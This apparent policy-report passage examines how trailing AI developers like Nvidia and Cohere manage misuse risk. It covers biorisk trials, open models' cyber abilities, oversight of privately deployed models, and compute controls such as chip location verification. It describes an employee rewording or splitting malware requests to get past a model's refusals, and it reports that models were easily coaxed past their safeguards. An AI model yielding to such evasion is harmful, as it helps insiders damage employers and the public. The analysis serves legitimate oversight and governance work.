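These figures are for the best open models, and Nvidia's models are further behind. Nemotron 3 Ultra mostly trails Kimi K2.6, which scored below Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch AI's index. Gemini 3 Pro is a closed model from November 2025, so Ultra was probably more than six months behind the frontier when Nvidia released it in June 2026.

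A lag of this length only delays a dangerous ability. If the leaders reached level D in January, the best open models would probably reach it between April and September.

### Whether trailing models are less protected

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it refused most hacking requests that were openly malicious. But it didn't refuse any of the ten tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models CAISI tested.

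The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks on offensive hacking or dual-use biology (work that could serve medicine or weapons). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

GLM-5.2 did well on some other safety tests. For example, CAISI tried to hijack it with publicly known attacks, and none worked. But resistance to hijacking protects a model's users and doesn't stop a user who wants to do harm.

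Trailing models are also attractive to attackers because they cost less to run. AISI ran models through a simulated attack on a company's network and estimated that each attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

Models behind the frontier can already do serious damage. Mozilla publishes security fixes for Firefox before all users have received the update, and an attacker who studies a fix can work out the flaw it repairs. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, although better models existed, used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

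The hardest attacks are still beyond open models. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21% on a test of how far a model can exploit flaws in the software that runs Chrome, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested the newer Kimi K3 and found that it was also well below the most recent leading models. It is therefore reasonable for a company behind the frontier not to worry about the most sophisticated attacks, at least for some months.

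Because criminals can already download GLM-5.3, the argument that Nvidia's and Cohere's models add little marginal risk is now stronger. But every company with a trailing model can make this argument by citing another company's model, and it fails for the first company to release a new dangerous ability without safeguards.

### Cohere's doubts about biological weapons

Cohere objected that research on biological weapons looked only at access to information and didn't systematically compare language models with the internet. It cited *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). Three of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research laboratory, and the others were mostly at universities and research institutes.

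Peppin and colleagues describe a biological attack as a chain of steps: forming the intention, choosing an agent, obtaining its genetic data, turning the data into something living, growing and testing it, and releasing it. A chatbot can easily help with the early steps, which are mostly about information. The later steps need equipment, materials and practical skill, and the paper cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have what those steps require. If AI helps with planning but attackers still fail in the laboratory, the overall risk may barely change.

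They found four experiments on whether chatbots help people plan an attack:

| Experiment | Participants | Internet-only comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | 9 to 12 students | No | Possible help |
| RAND, 2024 | 45 | Yes | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Yes | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Not stated | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

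Three of the four compared AI with the internet, so Cohere overstated this objection. Peppin and colleagues objected instead that the experiments were small and that companies had published too little about their methods. That criticism was fair, and it also applies to the reassuring results. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't mean that AI made no difference.

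Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 posed no immediate risk and called for better studies of future ones. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) had already called for such studies, including careful comparisons between models and the internet.

### What later trials found

Two much better studies from February 2026 compared novices who had AI and the internet with novices who had only the internet. The two studies got very different results.

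In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Some were multiple-choice questions about viruses, and others were long design or programming tasks with up to 13 hours to finish. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions experts had tried, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

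In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to work in a real laboratory, with or without AI, for 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught the volunteers any methods or told them which materials to choose.

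The volunteers practised measuring small amounts of liquid, then attempted the three main steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three steps (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they typically finished about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group did better on 21. The researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical laboratory task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62.

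The difference between the studies makes sense, because a chatbot can answer a question about cells but can't show a beginner how to keep them free of contamination. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube their most helpful resource. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences, and novices would have struggled to notice the mistakes.

These studies answer Cohere's objection about the internet, since both included an internet-only group. Hong and colleagues also tested much more than access to information, which answers part of the objection about the rest of the chain. But they didn't test whether AI helps people obtain materials, set up a laboratory or release a pathogen, and they gave their volunteers separate tasks rather than a complete project.

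The laboratory result supports Cohere's suspicion that earlier tests exaggerated the danger, but it isn't strong evidence that AI is harmless. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models in the trial are also out of date. The strongest model the volunteers could use was probably GPT-5, which scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index. In April 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. The index measures general ability and the scores are uncertain by several points, so Kimi K2.6 isn't necessarily better at biology. But anyone can now download a model about as capable as the best one in the trial, and later open models are stronger.

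### When the leaders added safeguards

Anthropic added biological safeguards before either study appeared. It had run its own trials in which novices planned how to acquire biological weapons, and found that AI helped them noticeably. According to Zhang and colleagues, this was one reason Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" in May 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic now run extra safeguards on the public versions of their leading models. CAISI needed these switched off to measure the models' full abilities.

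These decisions show that the companies thought the risk was serious enough to justify the expense, but they don't prove that the models could have caused a disaster, since a careful company will add safeguards while it is still unsure.

Open models reached a similar level of general ability within months. Claude Opus 4 scores 143.4 on Epoch AI's index, and an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba scored 145.8 in July 2025, two months after Opus 4 came out. That gap is too small to show that Qwen was better, but by April 2026 Kimi K2.6 was eight points above Opus 4. Open models had reached the level at which a leading developer had thought stronger protection necessary, roughly as the timeline predicts.

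In Zhang and colleagues' study, 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite their safeguards. Most of them used models older than Claude Opus 4, whose stricter protections may work better. But if frontier models' safeguards are easy to get around, a trailing model without safeguards adds less risk than the timeline suggests.

### METR's template for companies behind the frontier

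A company can have a fixed line without paying for laboratory trials. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a sample policy that starts with cheap tests and requires thorough ones only when a model gets better. A company can stay with the cheap tests while three things are true:

1. Its models score below the leading models of early 2024 on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
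2. They score well below those models and human experts on inexpensive tests related to biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
3. They have had no special training on chemical or biological data.

If any of these stops being true, the full measures apply immediately. The company must test for dangerous abilities, match its safeguards to the results and halt development if it can't. It must test again whenever it trains a model with four times as much effective compute, and at least every six months.

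This resembles Magic's policy, and METR lists the same 48.8% coding score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Magic used to set its 50% trigger. But METR uses coding tests mainly as a warning about AI research and has separate tests for biology. The third condition also covers specialised biology models. Nvidia makes some, and under that condition it couldn't treat them as safe just because they were behind on general tests.

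METR also asks companies to predict when their models will reach a threshold. A company can measure how scores rise as it trains larger models, then estimate how much compute it would take to get there. That would give a company like Magic time to design its evaluations before a model passes the threshold.

The main problem with the template is its age. Nemotron 3 Ultra is far better at coding than the leading models of early 2024, so Nvidia would already need the full measures. Most companies that train large models are probably in the same position. A small company in that position would need the full measures from the start, without the less expensive stage first.

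METR offers its thresholds only as examples, so a company could set higher ones if it had evidence that they were safe. For biology, it might set the threshold at the level of the leading models of mid-2025, because Hong and colleagues have measured how much those models help a novice in a laboratory. The template already allows a company to argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing it with a model that others have tested. The company would need to leave a margin, since the laboratory trial couldn't rule out an effect as large as 2.6. The same threshold would be too high for cyberattacks, because GLM-5.3 has already built working ones.

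### What would settle the question

For biology, the most useful evidence would come from repeating the laboratory trial with a current open-weight model whose refusals researchers had removed. If about 6.6% of the internet group again finished, the trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, four times as many as last time, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. That would be too expensive for Cohere, but governments or a group of developers could pay for it and share the results.

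If the AI group did no better in a trial that large, Cohere would have good reason to leave biology out of its framework for models of that strength. If twice as many people succeeded with AI, a company with a similar model could no longer call the danger speculative, even if ten competitors were ahead of it. Researchers would still need to study how people obtain materials, because a novice who can do the laboratory work but can't get the materials is much less dangerous.

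For cyberattacks, the best evidence would be which models criminals use. Weaker models add little risk if criminals nearly always choose the most capable model they can get. But if they often choose cheap models that nobody monitors, being behind the frontier is a poor reason for a developer to take fewer precautions. AI companies see only the misuse on their own services, so police and security firms would have to collect much of this evidence.

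Nvidia and Cohere could already test the marginal-risk argument each time they release a model. They could remove the refusals from both the new model and the best open-weight model available, then compare the two on hacking and biology. If the new model did worse on everything, they could fairly say it added little risk. If it did better at something dangerous, they would need to know, before publishing the weights, how much harm it could do.

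## What a developer can oversee when customers run the model

Cohere treats malware as an unlikely harm because employers control how their staff use AI. But many of its customers run the models themselves in private deployments, where Cohere has no access to their data or computers. It can't check whether the controls it relies on exist and work.

Sacra's *Enterprise Contracts Drive Cohere ARR*, a note for investors, puts private deployments at about 85% of Cohere's revenue. Nvidia also packages models in containers (software bundles with everything a program needs to run) for customers to use on their own computers. IBM publishes Granite's weights, so a company can run the models on its own servers without telling IBM.

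A bank or a navy has good reasons to keep its prompts private. A developer could still require customers to watch for serious misuse and report it, without reading any prompts itself. Cohere's published terms for customers who buy through resellers require neither monitoring nor reporting.

### Five ways to supply a model

A developer loses control gradually as the model moves away from its own computers. Cohere supplies models in all five of these ways, and Cohere's *Deployment Options* describes the first four:

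| Arrangement | Can the developer log use? | Filter requests? | Suspend a customer? | Patch the model? | Withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Yes | Yes | Yes, at once | Yes, for everyone | Yes |
| Third-party cloud | No, but the cloud company can | Through the cloud company | Through the cloud company | By supplying a new version | Through the cloud company |
| Customer's private cloud | No, but it can ask for usage reports | Only with filters it ships | By contract | If the customer installs the update | By demanding deletion |
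| Isolated site, with no outside connection | No, but it can ask for usage reports | Only with filters it ships | By contract | If the customer carries the update in | By demanding deletion, which is hard to check |
| Public download | No | Only with filters the user can leave out | No | If the user wants the new version | No |

Cohere has nearly complete control on its own service. Its *Commercial SaaS Agreement* allows it to monitor requests, prohibits customers from blocking the monitoring, and lets Cohere cancel their access at any time. But a contract can remove oversight even on a developer's own service. Google Cloud may log prompts to detect abuse, but for models outside its frontier category, it exempts customers with a master agreement from this logging by default.

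When a model runs on a third-party cloud, its developer depends on the cloud provider for oversight. Developers can't enter the accounts where Amazon's Bedrock service runs their models, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. They can still require monitoring as a condition of use, as Anthropic does for Claude Fable 5 and its successors. AWS's *Data retention* says that Amazon keeps the prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have people review them, while Anthropic receives nothing. No other models on Bedrock currently have this requirement. Cohere also sells models there, so it could ask for the same.

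In a private deployment, Cohere supplies the containers and the customer manages the computers. If the site is isolated, the customer uses a licence to download the containers on a connected computer, then copies them across. Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments* says customers can then copy a container "anywhere you want", and describes no licence check when the model runs. Cohere may therefore know that a customer downloaded a model, but not how many copies are running. Nvidia's containers also start without an outside connection once the files are in place, according to NVIDIA's *Air-Gap Deployment*.

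Cohere could build in an expiry date, so that a model stopped working unless the customer renewed the licence. Cohere could then suspend a model even at an isolated site. But many customers choose private deployment so that no foreign company or government can switch off their AI, and they would probably refuse a model with an expiry date.

### What remains when nobody at the developer is watching

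Training a model to refuse works wherever the model runs, because the refusals are built in. But if a user at an isolated site repeatedly rewords a request, Cohere won't notice the pattern or close the account. A customer who has the weights can also weaken the refusals. If the refusals fail, the customer bears most of the loss. Under its *Client License Agreement* of July 2026, which covers products bought through a reseller, Cohere supplies these products "as is" and limits its liability to what the client paid in the previous 12 months. Contracts that Cohere signs directly with customers may be different.

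Filters can catch requests that the model should have refused. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails and IBM's Granite Guardian run on a customer's own computers, so they don't need to send anything to the developer. These filters work only if the customer turns them on, and somebody has to investigate what they catch. Attackers also find ways around filters over time, and a developer that never sees the failures will be slow to fix them. The customer is responsible if it leaves a filter off, but even a customer that uses one properly has little way of knowing what it misses.

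Cohere's strongest powers over a private deployment come from its contracts. Its usage policy forbids customers from creating viruses or breaking into computer systems, and its licence agreement forbids them from letting their staff do so. Cohere can audit a customer's use with ten days' written notice. If Cohere ends the agreement, the customer has five days to delete the products and must certify the deletion if Cohere asks.

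These powers are useful only if Cohere has a reason to use them. The agreement doesn't require clients to keep records of prompts, and ten days is long enough to delete any that exist. The agreement does require the client to compensate Cohere if someone sues over the client's breach, but this does little to prevent an attack.

A developer can sign its model files so that customers can detect tampering. The developer calculates a digital fingerprint of the files and signs it with a private key. The customer uses the developer's public certificate to check that the files match the signed fingerprint. The check fails if even one parameter has changed. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, recommends checking the signature each time someone uploads a model, selects it for an application or uses it to make another one.

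*Position*, a 2025 paper on the supply chain of machine learning models, warns that an attacker could replace a model with malware, and reports that attackers have already exploited some weaknesses in that chain. NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and by October 2025 Cohere had signed all its Command models on the download site Hugging Face, according to Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025).

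A signature shows where a model came from but not whether it is safe, so a model that helps with malware can have a valid signature. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), which Cohere helped to found, presents signing as a way to build trust between model producers and users. Signing does not protect the public from a dishonest user, who can skip the check. The developer is responsible for keeping its signing key secure, and the customer is responsible for verifying the files.

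Vetting customers can keep a model away from obvious criminals. Cohere bans use from several countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and bans supply to people under sanctions. But a client who buys through a reseller can accept the licence agreement by starting to use the product, so Cohere may have to rely on the reseller's checks. Vetting applies to the organisation, while the person who misuses the model may be one of 50,000 employees. The employer would be responsible for that person's misuse, whereas the reseller or Cohere would be responsible for supplying a criminal gang.

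Cohere also sends out updated containers when it finds security flaws. Under the reseller terms, the client must test every update itself. It doesn't have to install them, but it can lose technical support if it falls more than two updates behind. An isolated site could therefore keep running a version with a known flaw long after Cohere had fixed it.

The remaining source of oversight is reporting by customers. Cohere's usage policy asks anyone who discovers a violation to "please notify us immediately". The agreement also requires clients to send usage reports, but these exclude confidential information from their prompts and answers. Cohere may learn from them that a client's use has doubled, but not why. Because the policy only asks customers to report misuse, it is unclear whether anyone would be held accountable for failing to do so.

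### An employee who wants malware

Suppose an insurance company runs one of Cohere's Command models and North, Cohere's workplace assistant, on an isolated network. An employee who expects to lose his job asks the model for a program that spreads across the company's servers and encrypts its files.

The model may refuse, but malware isn't one of the five areas that Cohere's core safety training covers, and the employee can keep trying. He might ask for one harmless-looking part at a time, or describe the program as a test of the company's backups.

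The company has the best chance of noticing. Çelebi (2025) reported in *Cohere launches North for secure AI agent deployment* that North has strict access controls and keeps audit trails of what it generates, so there is probably a record with the employee's name on it. But someone has to read the record or set up software to search it. If the company ran only the model, without North, it would have to build its own logs. Its security team might not discover the program until files started to disappear.

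The company also has to stop the employee, because the agreement forbids it to allow this use. If customers' personal data leaked, privacy law would probably require the company to tell a regulator and the people affected, but neither duty requires it to tell Cohere.

Cohere would probably never find out. The usage report wouldn't include the prompts, and Cohere would have no reason to order an audit. The customer might not want to tell Cohere, since that would mean admitting a breach of its contract. It might also see the problem as a dishonest employee and not think of the model as a cause.

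Cohere might not find out even if the employee attacked another company and the attack made the news. Investigators would have the malware, but code can rarely be traced to the model that helped write it. They would find the link to Cohere only if they searched the employee's computer or his employer's logs.

The same request might succeed on Cohere's own service, but Cohere could find it later, close the account, check whether other customers had used the same trick, and train its next model to refuse it. With the isolated model, the trick could keep working for every other customer with the same version.

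### Governments and armed forces

Government and defence customers need isolation most, and Cohere is selling more to them. In May 2026 it announced that it had obtained FedRAMP High authorisation, which lets American federal agencies use its models for sensitive work. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for checking the security of cloud services, and High is its strictest level. Cohere was listed in under 90 days because it put its models on Game Warden, a platform that already had the authorisation. Game Warden belongs to Second Front Systems, which serves civilian agencies, the military and the intelligence services.

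A FedRAMP High authorization is good evidence that the platform protects an agency's data, but like IBM's ISO certificate, it doesn't show what the model would help someone do.

Cohere is also working with the defence company Thales on AI agents for the Royal Canadian Navy. Thales announced in October 2026 that the agents would take over some of the routine work of maintaining patrol and support ships, while navy staff oversee the agents. Ivan Zhang, one of Cohere's founders, said such agents can work "in disconnected environments". Navies need this because a ship at sea can't always reach a data centre. If an agent makes a mistake there, the crew has to catch it, and Cohere will hear about it only if the navy reports it.

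Maintenance is a fairly safe place to start, but Cohere's plans for defence go beyond it. When it announced its partnership with Second Front, Cohere (2025) suggested that AI could analyse data in real time to inform "operational planning and strategy".

Some such uses may conflict with Cohere's own rules. Its usage policy forbids activities related to producing weapons, and any use where a failure could reasonably be expected to cause death. The published policy allows exceptions for research but doesn't mention any for governments. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, by contrast, allows for contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission. Cohere may have such agreements privately. If it doesn't, it is relying on defence customers to follow rules that don't suit their work very well, and it can't check whether they comply.

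### The case for leaving oversight to the customer

Privacy is the simplest reason for a developer not to see its customers' prompts. A hospital's prompts contain medical records, and a bank's contain account details. If every developer kept copies, a thief could steal the secrets of thousands of customers by breaking into one company. For an intelligence agency, sending prompts to a supplier could itself be a serious security breach.

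Governments also want to avoid depending on foreign companies. In October 2026, Canada promised to invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere. *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists control over where data is stored and who can access it as a main reason. *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that Québec's government has an agreement with Cohere to explore uses of AI in the province's public service.

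The customer is also often better able than the developer to monitor use. A bank's security team knows which employee tests its defences and which works in payroll, so it can tell whose request for attack code is suspicious, while Cohere would see only two similar prompts. The bank can then interview the employee, remove his access to other systems and call the police.

Monitoring paying customers wouldn't stop criminals from using Command A+ to make malware, because they can already download it. It would be odd to monitor a bank strictly while giving everyone else the same model.

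### The case against

All of this assumes that the customer is honest and competent. The bank's controls work against a dishonest employee, but not against managers who break the rules themselves. A government that used a model for illegal surveillance would be the only party with records of that use.

Customers can also miss patterns that a developer would see. Each of 20 companies may think an unusual request is a one-off, but a developer that heard from all of them could recognise a common method of attack. Aviation authorities collect reports from many airlines for a similar reason.

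The most serious problem is that Cohere can't learn from what happens when customers run the model. If it received no reports of misuse, it couldn't tell whether misuse was rare or customers weren't reporting it. Cohere's safeguards also get little testing against people who really want to defeat them. Red-teaming helps, but hired testers have limited time and may not think of what an angry employee would try.

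This problem remains even though Command A+ is publicly available to download. An insider has access to a company's network that an outsider lacks, and learning how insiders misuse a model would help Cohere protect its other customers. Privacy is a strong enough reason for the developer not to read prompts routinely, but it is not a good reason for customers to withhold a count of serious incidents.

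### Monitoring without reading customers' data

Developers of leading models have faced the same conflict on their own services and made several attempts to resolve it in 2026. In June, Anthropic required businesses that used Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers on Bedrock, where data had previously stayed with Amazon, had to let Anthropic receive and review their data. Customers objected, and Anthropic changed the policy within three months, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

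Its replacement is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer can keep the conversations in its own cloud storage and encrypt them with its own keys, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. An automated system looks for misuse and sends anything suspicious to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic developed this with more than 100 customers, many of whom wanted the reviewer to be "one of their own", TechRadar reported. The system entered public beta in November, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

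In August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system with a similar aim. CX Today describes it as a way to monitor for misuse without retaining prompts and outputs.

Simpler methods are more mature. When Anthropic has agreed not to store a customer's conversations, it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it can see that a request was flagged without having the request itself. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, Amazon keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

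Help Net Security lists the products that Anthropic's new system will support, and all of them run through Anthropic or a large cloud company. The same approach could also work on an isolated server, which isn't on the list, because a classifier can run without a connection. Cohere could ship a classifier in its containers and have it store flagged conversations on the customer's computers. Each month, the customer would review the flags and send Cohere the totals, such as "14 flagged for malware, 12 false alarms, 2 confirmed". The totals could go in the existing usage report and would reveal very little about the customer's business.

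The main weakness is that a dishonest customer could switch off the classifier or report zero. A signature would show that the customer had received the right classifier, but not that it was running. Cohere could use its audit rights to check a few customers each year. These checks wouldn't catch every dishonest customer, but they would give customers who weren't checked a reason to report accurately.

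Some intelligence agencies would refuse to share even the total number of incidents. They could instead report to a government body with the right security clearance, which could tell Cohere about a weakness in the model without revealing its source. The Canadian AI Safety Institute might be able to do this for Canadian agencies, since Cohere has promised to keep working with it as a condition of Canada's investment. Canada will pay in stages and expects regular reports on Cohere's other promises, such as those about jobs, so it could ask for incident totals at the same time.

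### How to find out whether customers' controls work

Much of the disagreement depends on how often companies catch misuse of a model they run themselves, and nobody has published that figure. Cohere could measure it with a few willing customers. Testers would pose as employees, ask the model for malware in different ways, and record whether the company noticed and how long it took. Only a few managers would know about the test in advance.

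A test of 30 attempts could be enough. A customer that catches 90% of such attempts has only a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). If a customer caught all 30, and the attempts were realistic and varied, Cohere could reasonably conclude that the customer normally catches at least 90% and rely on its controls. If the customer missed half of them, Cohere would have to stop counting workplace controls as a reason to rate malware as unlikely.

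The test would show whether companies notice misuse, but not how often real employees attempt it. Cohere would need the monthly totals to estimate that. If customers with working classifiers confirmed no cases in a million requests, the true rate would probably be below about three in a million. Cohere could also compare the totals with those from its own service, where it can check the classifier's accuracy directly. A much higher rate in private deployments would be a strong reason to make reports compulsory, while a very low rate would support leaving oversight to the customer.

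## Whether a chipmaker's commitments should cover the compute it sells

Nvidia's framework assesses the models and other AI products that Nvidia makes, but not the chips that other companies use to train their models. Yet chips account for nearly all of Nvidia's influence on frontier AI. The company's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November, according to *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026). About 93% of that, or $108 billion, came from data centres. Epoch AI estimated around the start of 2026 that Nvidia's chips supplied roughly 60% of the world's AI compute, and that Google and Amazon supplied much of the rest.

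Pretraining Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia's largest open model, took about as much compute as 2,100 of the company's H100 chips could provide in three months. Even at $100,000 per chip, a high estimate, $108 billion in quarterly chip revenue would mean more than a million chips sold. Nvidia assesses its own models in some detail but promises nothing about the compute behind most other models.

Nvidia can leave the compute it sells out of its framework without breaking the Seoul commitments, which in AGORA's copy apply only to frontier models and systems. But it should probably promise more than they require. It could check customers and report very large orders without changing its chips. In November 2026 it began to do some of this, though its aim was to keep its chips from Chinese companies.

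### Why compute is a good place to set conditions

The standard argument comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms and compute, and compute is the easiest of the three to control. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object that only one buyer can have. A supplier can count chips and refuse to sell them. Very few companies can make advanced chips, so a rule needs only their cooperation.

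Large clusters are also hard to hide. In training, an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. To reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a developer would need:

**10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 32,000 chips**

A company that wants 32,000 H100s has to order them, house them and secure enough electricity to run them. Nvidia could therefore learn about such a project months before the developer had a model to test.

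The argument is weaker for models behind the frontier. Magic's training run cost $4 million. At $2 per chip-hour, a developer could spend that much to rent about 2,800 H100s from a cloud company for a month without Nvidia knowing. Conditions on very large orders would cover the first developers to reach a dangerous ability, but would often miss later developers with fewer safeguards.

### What Nvidia could promise

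*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud companies find out who their customers are before renting them large amounts of compute, as banks must before opening an account. These companies are well placed to do this because they can see how much compute a customer uses and can suspend the service at any time.

Nvidia is often a step further from the developer, because it sells many of its chips to server makers and cloud companies, which then supply the developer. It would need to pass the duty on by making each buyer agree to identify its own large customers and keep the records.

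Nvidia could commit to telling a government body when a buyer, together with its affiliates, acquires enough compute to train a frontier model within a few months. The reporting threshold should be an amount of compute rather than a number of chips, because each new generation of chips does more work per chip. This would be one of the easiest commitments to make, since Nvidia would only have to report facts from its own order book.

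**Location verification.** Nvidia could require buyers to show that chips remain where they are supposed to be.

Nvidia could decline to sell large clusters to any frontier developer that has no published safety framework. This promise would have the most direct link to the Seoul commitments, but it would also be the hardest to apply. Mistral has no framework but belongs to Nvidia's open-model coalition, so Nvidia would have to refuse a partner or make an exception. Nvidia would also have to judge what counts as a framework. METR did not accept IBM's newsroom post as one, and a developer could quickly write something similar.

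Nvidia could promise to build and test chip features for verifying limits on the size of training runs, so that governments would have them if they ever agreed to such limits. Each government would want evidence that the others were complying. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors could later check these fingerprints against the developer's account of the run, without the developer publishing its weights.

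### How a chip can show where it is

A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that a chip is nearby. Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describe a system that uses this. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the round trip:

**maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

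Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, including the round trip, it must be within about 500 kilometres. Shenzhen is 2,600 kilometres away, so a round trip by fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. An operator can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer than it is.

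The method can show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That corresponds to an error of a third of a millisecond in the round-trip time.

Location verification has bigger limits than its accuracy:

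- It doesn't show who is using a chip. A developer in Shanghai can rent one in Malaysia and never move it.
- A slow reply proves nothing by itself, since the cause could be a congested network.
- A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't reply at all.
- Someone who extracted the secret key could put it in another device, which would answer from the approved site while the real chip was elsewhere.

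Chips in storage illustrate the third limit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that computers often sit in boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A smuggler could move them during that time. The chips would then fail to appear when expected, so a missing reply should lead to a visit.

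Inspectors can check a sample of a site's chips instead of all of them, provided they choose the sample themselves, because a check of chips chosen by the customer proves almost nothing. If 5% of the chips are missing, a random check of 60 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95).

### Nvidia's case for promising less

Nvidia objects to built-in controls mainly on security grounds. Its chief security officer, David Reber (2025), wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor would give someone hidden access to it. Reber argued that a secret way in for a government is a weakness that criminals and hostile states can find too. The same kinds of chip run hospital scanners, financial systems and scientific research,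 so an attacker who found the switch could do enormous damage.

This is a strong argument against remote shutdown, but it hardly applies to a customer check and has limited force against location verification, which doesn't let anyone turn the chip off. Reber himself distinguished hardware controls from optional software that the user controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone.

The variety of uses also supports the more general argument that a chip is not dangerous in itself. A hospital and a malware developer can buy the same chip, and Nvidia can't tell from the order what either will do with it. That is a good reason not to screen everyone who buys a few chips. But few buyers order 32,000, and Nvidia can much more easily ask them about their plans.

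Nvidia says decisions about chip exports belong to governments. In a statement of 30 November 2026, it expressed "confidence in Congress, working with the Administration, to establish appropriate limits", including which chips may go to countries of concern and in what quantities. Elected governments have a better claim than a chipmaker to decide which countries may buy. But Nvidia also lobbies the governments whose rules it says it will follow, so it can't present those rules as entirely someone else's decision.

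Nvidia also puts much of the responsibility for use on buyers. Asked how its chips reached China, Huang said it happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", The Korea Times reported. He described the supply chain as too complicated to track. Several companies can handle a chip between Nvidia and its final user, but Nvidia can make each of them keep records as a condition of getting more chips. Buyers have a strong reason to agree while demand exceeds supply.

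### Which objections apply to which measures

Critics of compute controls raise other problems, and Sastry and colleagues discuss several of them although they favour such controls. Most apply to some measures and not others:

| Measure | Needs a change to the chip? | Most serious objections |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | No | Shell companies can pass them, and customer lists are commercially sensitive |
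| Reports of very large orders | No | Buyers can split orders or rent compute |
| Location verification | Not necessarily, since software can do some of it | It can't identify the user, and some buyers may choose a rival's chips |
| Refusal to supply | No | A private company becomes a gatekeeper |
| Verifying agreements | Probably | New features could have security flaws or expose trade secrets |
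| Remote shutdown | Yes | An attacker or a hostile government could use it |

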